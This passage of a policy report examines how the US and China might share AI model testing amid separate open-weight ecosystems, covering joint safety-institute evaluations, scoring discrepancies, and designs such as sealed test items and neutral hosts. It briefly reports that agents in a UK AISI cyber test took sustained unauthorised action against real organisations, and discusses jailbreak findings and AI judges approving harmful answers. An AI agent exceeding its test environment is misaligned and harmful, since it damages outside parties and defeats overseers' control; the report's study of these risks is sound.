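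National authorities also choose which dangers to prioritize. The Chinese standard sets detailed pass marks for political content, while China handles loss of control mostly through non-binding frameworks. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought the three Chinese companies' grades largely reflected China's regulations, and told all three to do more than defer to those regulations. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, received the lowest grade, although Europe has some of the world's strictest AI laws. But the institute finished collecting evidence before all the legal deadlines had arrived, so Mistral's grade is not a fair measure of European enforcement.

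China's October draft may become the best test of this position. It would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find software flaws, according to Baptista. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may go further and apply stricter rules to riskier weights. If the government used these powers to block the publication of a model like GLM-5.3, it would enforce a norm that Z.ai followed for only two weeks, and foreign criminals would have to find another model.

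### If competition decides

Developers may be responding mainly to customers, investors and rivals, in which case a split would change little. This explanation fits the decline in disclosure on Hugging Face, which happened without a split. It also fits two recent decisions by Alibaba, neither of which appears to have depended on a safety norm. Alibaba kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model on its own servers, which Webster thinks was probably for business reasons. With Qwen 3.8, it resumed publishing the weights of its top models and asked outside companies that host them for a share of the revenue.

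Sharing a hub did not make developers copy each other's tests. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how DeepSeek and Alibaba released models within weeks of a comparable open-weight model that another developer had evaluated before release, but presented no comparable evaluations of their own. They may have tested their models privately, but outsiders could not verify this.

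Competition explains the events of late 2026 less well. Moonshot deliberately gave up 9.5 points on a test that some customers care about, and DeepSeek announced in December that it might withhold the weights of its best models. These steps may also have been good business, because a company that caused a major cyberattack would lose customers and attract regulators. But they suggest that companies can become more careful within months while governments are adding restrictions.

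The claim that separation matters little also relies on evidence from a time when open-model ecosystems are still mostly connected. Even if norms have stayed much the same under bans on government use, that doesn't show what would happen if new weights stopped crossing national borders.

Özcan and colleagues would apply the safeguard earlier, before anyone uploads the weights. They want developers to open a model in stages, and only when credible evidence shows that they can control its risks. On this view, where the weights are stored matters little, because a model gives the same dangerous answer whether someone downloaded it from Hugging Face or ModelScope. Developers could follow this rule in completely separate ecosystems, but it protects much less if only one country adopts it, since users who want an unsafe model can get one from the other country.

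Mistral told Axios that there is also a risk in "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else", and that objection applies here too. Evidence that outsiders can check would partly answer it, but those outsiders would need access to the model before its developer published the weights, as UK AISI and CAISI had with Kimi K3.

The new Chinese release policies also depend on knowing how good foreign models are. Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and DeepSeek plans to compare each new model with the leading closed ones, most of which are American. If American developers stopped publishing scores, or blocked Chinese testers from their services, both companies would have to guess. Rules like Moonshot's also become looser over time, because each stronger model that someone else releases raises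 the limit for the next developer.

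## How testing can be shared when distribution is separate

Moonshot and DeepSeek could still compare their models with American ones if a third party tested the American models and shared the results. Government institutes in ten jurisdictions already run some tests together. Their experience shows that testers have to share a lot besides the model, and that scores alone can mislead. The parties to any such arrangement have to agree on who supplies the model, who runs the test, what each side sees, who can check the result and what people may keep secret.

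### One model, three institutes, three scores

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, started in November 2024. Its members run joint tests mainly to practice testing together, not to rate models.

In the pilot, American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the model's scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States', even though the American and Singaporean prompts included the same eight worked examples. The institutes then shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found that their programs extracted answers differently and cut off the model's reasoning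 at different lengths. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

A second gap came from differences in prompting, not a mistake. On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American institute's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. The Americans had written more detailed instructions and told the model to reason step by step. Their score was closer to the model's best performance, and the other two were closer to what a casual user would get.

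These institutes trusted one another and met weekly. If an American and a Chinese institute had exchanged only the first set of GSM8K scores, each might have suspected the other of cheating.

Singapore led two larger tests in 2025, one of chat models and one of AI agents, which use tools such as email and file search. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report the first, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the second:

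| | Chat models | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Ten, including Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi and Kiswahili | Nine, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay dropped |
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | One closed and one smaller open-weight model, both unnamed |
| Tasks | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information |
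| Acceptable behaviour, average | 85.1% for one model, 73.7% for the other | 46% for the closed model, 23% for the open one |
| Cases where an AI judge and a person disagreed | Up to 18.9%, in Japanese | 15–36% for one judge, 23–41% for the other |

The lower figures for agents don't prove that agents are less safe. The models and tasks were different, and an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or not managing to use its tools. When tested in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

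The disagreements would matter a lot if two countries relied on AI judges to compare their results. Often a chat model gave a warning followed by harmful instructions, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In the agent test, the judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. People also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

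National law also complicated the scoring. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer broke no law there.

Britain led a separate set of cyber tests, in which the British, Australian and EU institutes ran two open models on 119 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each, and then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text a model could process barely helped, but one model did worse when its answers were more random. The United States did not take part, but its institute, CAISI, had written and published an implementation of the harder exercises, which the testers used.

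*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined who did what in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, but Singapore ran them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, and the records don't show whether they chose this. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best able to notice the errors had little control over the scoring.

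A Chinese institute that joined on the same terms might translate prompts and mark answers without running an American model. That would improve the Chinese-language results, but China would still have to trust the other results without checking them.

### The Seoul meeting and the absent member

The network changed its name in late 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

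UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how the institutes met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first joint guidance. That guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises testers to always score answers in the same way. It allows them to adapt the prompts to each model if they want to know the most it can do, because a badly suited prompt makes a model look weaker than it is. If the institutes had followed this advice in the pilot, they could have avoided the first gap and explained the second in advance.

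The guidance doesn't cover red-teaming, agent tests or tests of how a model tends to behave, so it gives no agreed method for checking whether a model's safeguards hold or whether an agent will let people stop it. The members intend to work on agents next. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the one in July 2025. Two members, Britain and the United States, have since tested Kimi K3 together. UK AISI made bilateral agreements with Australia and Germany in May and June 2026.

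China is not a member of the network. Its involvement in the network's meetings and joint tests was still uncertain in early 2025, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). Admitting China would not make the network neutral, because NIST (2026) states that CAISI will use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

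### What China's safety association can do

In February 2025, China launched its own counterpart in Paris, a coalition of existing bodies called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. They have credibly claimed government support, but CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government is unclear.

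CnAISDA can bring together the people needed to discuss shared testing. On 18 July 2026 it held a closed-door session in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including members of British, American, Singaporean and South Korean delegations. They discussed test methods and whether countries could recognise one another's standards, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. The institute describes CnAISDA as "representing China" in exchanges with foreign safety bodies.

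Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, CnAISDA does not test models itself, but three of its members do: CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. A foreign institute could agree the terms of a joint test through CnAISDA and then work with the Shanghai laboratory, which already runs some of its tests on UK AISI's free software. This would suit a test of a published model, but it would work less well if the test required a Chinese company to hand over an unreleased model or a ministry to approve the export of one. Nothing in CnAISDA's known structure gives it the power to order either, and a foreign partner might not know which ministry could.

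### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have also started to talk about AI directly. Their last formal talks were in May 2024, and later that year they agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.

The agreement to hold a new dialogue is well established, because both governments announced it. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed to government talks on AI during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, and that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson discussed the plan a few days later. The Chinese announcement did not describe the scope of the talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would try to keep powerful models from "non-state actors" and could start in four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in Concordia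 AI's newsletter. That would have meant mid-July at the latest, but on 4 September Chen, a Reuters correspondent, reported that officials were planning the talks for mid-September. The Americans wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI.

The incident channel has weaker support. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House said China and the US would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Beijing did not immediately comment. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two sides agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

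The outcome of the November summit in Shenzhen is known mainly from officials' remarks. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but did not define it. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

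None of this commits anyone to share a test result. An incident channel would help most after something had gone wrong. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, for example, an American official could explain that it was not a state attack. The two sides would have to decide in advance what counts as an incident, who answers the call and how quickly. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" if no agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up. The warning applies to both countries, because America's CAISI has changed its head twice this year and China's CnAISDA runs no tests.

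American and Chinese experts see room for technical exchange, but on different terms. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend a modest exchange of good practice, with access to American models "off the table". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging evaluation and red-teaming methods, but only reciprocally, and thinks China would refuse to be "folded passively" into American frameworks. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University worries that the United States is already shaping much of the agenda. An exchange that gave neither country access to the other's models could satisfy all three.

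### Five ways to share a test

| Design | Who supplies the model | Who runs the test | What the other country sees | What it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common test items | Each country, for its own tests | Each country | The items and the scores | Separate hubs, use and access restrictions; an exchange restriction only if the items are already public |
| Exchanged results | Each country, for its own tests | Each country | Scores, or only whether a model passed a threshold | The same; under an exchange restriction, only public reports |
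| Third-country testing | Developers in both countries | An institute elsewhere | The institute's report | All four, if both governments let developers deal with the institute |
| Legal exemptions | Whoever published it | Any tester who qualifies | Findings and flaw reports | Use and exchange restrictions; an access restriction only if the exemption covers weights |
| Neutral host | Developers who choose to upload | Anyone with access | Files and records | Separate hubs and most use restrictions |

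### A small common set of items

If American and Chinese institutes agreed on 200 questions and each tested its own country's models on them, neither would need the other country's model weights. The shared questions would also serve as anchors to link their larger national tests.

The main danger is that developers train on the questions. The institutes could publish 100 of them and keep 100 sealed. If a model got 80% of the published questions right but only 60% of equally difficult sealed ones, luck would be an unlikely explanation. With only 25 questions in each half, luck could plausibly produce the same gap. A smaller set reveals fewer questions but also makes cheating harder to detect. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), concludes that testers have to withhold a large share of a test set to reduce contamination much, and suggests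 that impartial bodies keep the withheld part.

Each side would also want to know that the other had not swapped the sealed questions after seeing the scores. An institute could publish a hash of the sealed file before testing starts, then open the file to the other side afterwards so it can check the hash. The institute should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, or someone could confirm a guess about a short question by computing its hash. Opening the file reveals the questions, so the institutes would need new ones each round.

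Some test questions, such as those about making pathogens, are too dangerous to share. ISED proposes that testers who withhold such questions describe how they wrote and validated them, perhaps with invented examples. The other country could then judge the method but not repeat the test. Cyber tests are easier to share because testers can build them from flaws that software makers have already fixed and published.

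### Exchanging results without weights

Each country could instead run its own tests on its own models and send only the results. This design is the easiest to start, because the institutes don't have to agree on a single question, but it is also the easiest to abuse, because an institute can report only its best run. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer 10% of the time, and an institute runs the same test of 100 prompts five times. The best run will typically show a rate of 6% or 7%. In the pilot, the three institutes discussed registering each experiment in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results, which would make selective reporting harder.

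Both sides could also start by testing an open-weight model that each can download, then comparing their scores. A gap like Singapore's on GSM8K would reveal a difference in method before the two sides disputed results for a secret model. This comparison would not catch an institute that tested the shared model honestly but lied about its own country's best one. Outsiders can detect such a lie only if they can run that model or read its transcripts.

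Transcripts would also reveal the most. An attacker could learn what works from a transcript of a model breaking into a simulated company, and a rival government could use a precise score to judge how useful the model might be for espionage. The institutes could report only whether a model passed a threshold, such as completing half of an attack. That would reveal much less, but it would not be enough for Moonshot, whose policy on releasing weights depends on how its model compares with the strongest existing ones.

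Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the two institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide on the rest case by case. ISED instead divides recipients into the public, trusted bodies and the model's developer, and gives members of the network as examples of trusted bodies that could receive jailbreak findings. A Chinese institute would not be among those examples, and under ISED's scheme it would get only the public version unless someone decided to treat it as a trusted body.

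### Testing in a third country

An institute in a country that deals with both sides could test American and Chinese models on the same machines with the same scoring. Singapore has come closest to doing this. In the chat test, it ran one French and one American model in all ten languages, and Australia and Japan repeated part of the work on their own systems. A suspicious government would want this kind of check. But the test needed no government's permission because both models were open-weight, and since neither was Chinese, it didn't show whether Beijing would accept the result.

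For a withheld model, the institute could receive the weights or test through the developer's service. Having the weights would allow much deeper tests, but it would create a second place from which they could be stolen. The developer's government might also need to license the export, and American rules can restrict passing controlled technology on from a third country. If the institute used the developer's service, the weights would stay with the developer, but the developer could record the test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) finds that current methods do too little to protect evaluators from this. The institute could reserve its most sensitive questions for models it runs itself, but it would then have no results on those questions for models it tests through a developer's service.

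The host would also need very good security to stop the models it tests from causing harm outside the test environment. In autumn 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It then tightened the security of its test environment. An institute with less money and experience could have a similar accident with another country's model, and the country whose systems were hit might treat it as an attack.

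A third country also has its own interests. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, and Britain tests models jointly with the United States. Either could still host the tests, but both sides would want to see the contracts and choose some of the questions. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the work. If China could not get direct access to an American model, it could still design one part of the test and read the full logs on the host's premises.

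### Protecting testers and their reports

Some of the contact that a split would cut off could continue under a clear rule permitting it, without a new institution. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish research done in good faith. A developer could make that promise for its own service, but governments would have to exempt American testers from export rules and Chinese testers from limits on disclosing flaws.

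A useful exemption would name the activities it covers: downloading a foreign model for tests, running it on an isolated machine, reporting a flaw to its developer and answering the developer's questions. It would explicitly apply even when the developer is on the Entity List. IEEE and NeurIPS both barred people whom the law allowed to take part, so a vague exemption would probably change little. The American exemption for standards work shows that the government can write a useful one, though it took years to become broad enough.

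Flaw reports are also the riskiest material to exempt. A report that lets Z.ai reproduce a jailbreak would let a thief or an intelligence agency use it too, perhaps against American models with the same weakness. If China applied its two-day reporting rule to AI models, officials would get a copy before most users were protected. The tester could first send a general description and a few prompts that trigger the flaw, and give the complete method only if the developer couldn't find the cause. This would slow the repair but reveal less if the report reached the wrong people.

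An exemption doesn't oblige anyone to publish a model, so it would not help American testers if China kept its best weights at home.

### A neutral host, and what RISC-V gained by moving

RISC-V is a public specification of the basic instructions a processor carries out, and anyone may design a chip around it without paying a licence fee. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began it in 2010, and a foundation in Delaware later took charge of it. Foreign members feared that the US government might restrict their participation, as it had restricted Huawei's access to American technology. It had not done so, but the foundation moved to Switzerland, completing the move in March 2020. American and Chinese companies both remained members.

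After the move, an American rule aimed at the foundation itself would have less effect. American export law still applied to the foundation's American members, wherever they met. In October 2023 several members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to restrict Americans' work with Chinese organisations on RISC-V, and in 2024 the department said it was reviewing the risks. The move also did not give Chinese chip designers access to the advanced factories and design software that American controls deny them. Switzerland has its own rules too, and adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia in 2022.

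A model hub in Geneva would have the same limits. China could block it as it blocks Hugging Face, and the United States could forbid American companies to upload to it or rent it servers. The hub's managers would also have to decide whether to carry models stripped of their safeguards. RISC-V's managers never faced such a decision, because a chip specification is not dangerous to read. Locating the hub in a neutral country would not settle what level of risk both governments accept.

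A neutral host could do more with small public records than with weights. It could list each model's hash, base model, known flaws and any safer successor. A tester in either country could then check a file from a local hub and see a correction that the hub had missed. The list would leak little as long as it left out flaws that people could still exploit, and both countries could keep full copies in case one of them blocked the site. The host would be a poor place for sealed test questions, because holding both countries' questions would attract the same kind of attack that Hugging Face suffered in July, and one break-in could spoil both countries' tests.
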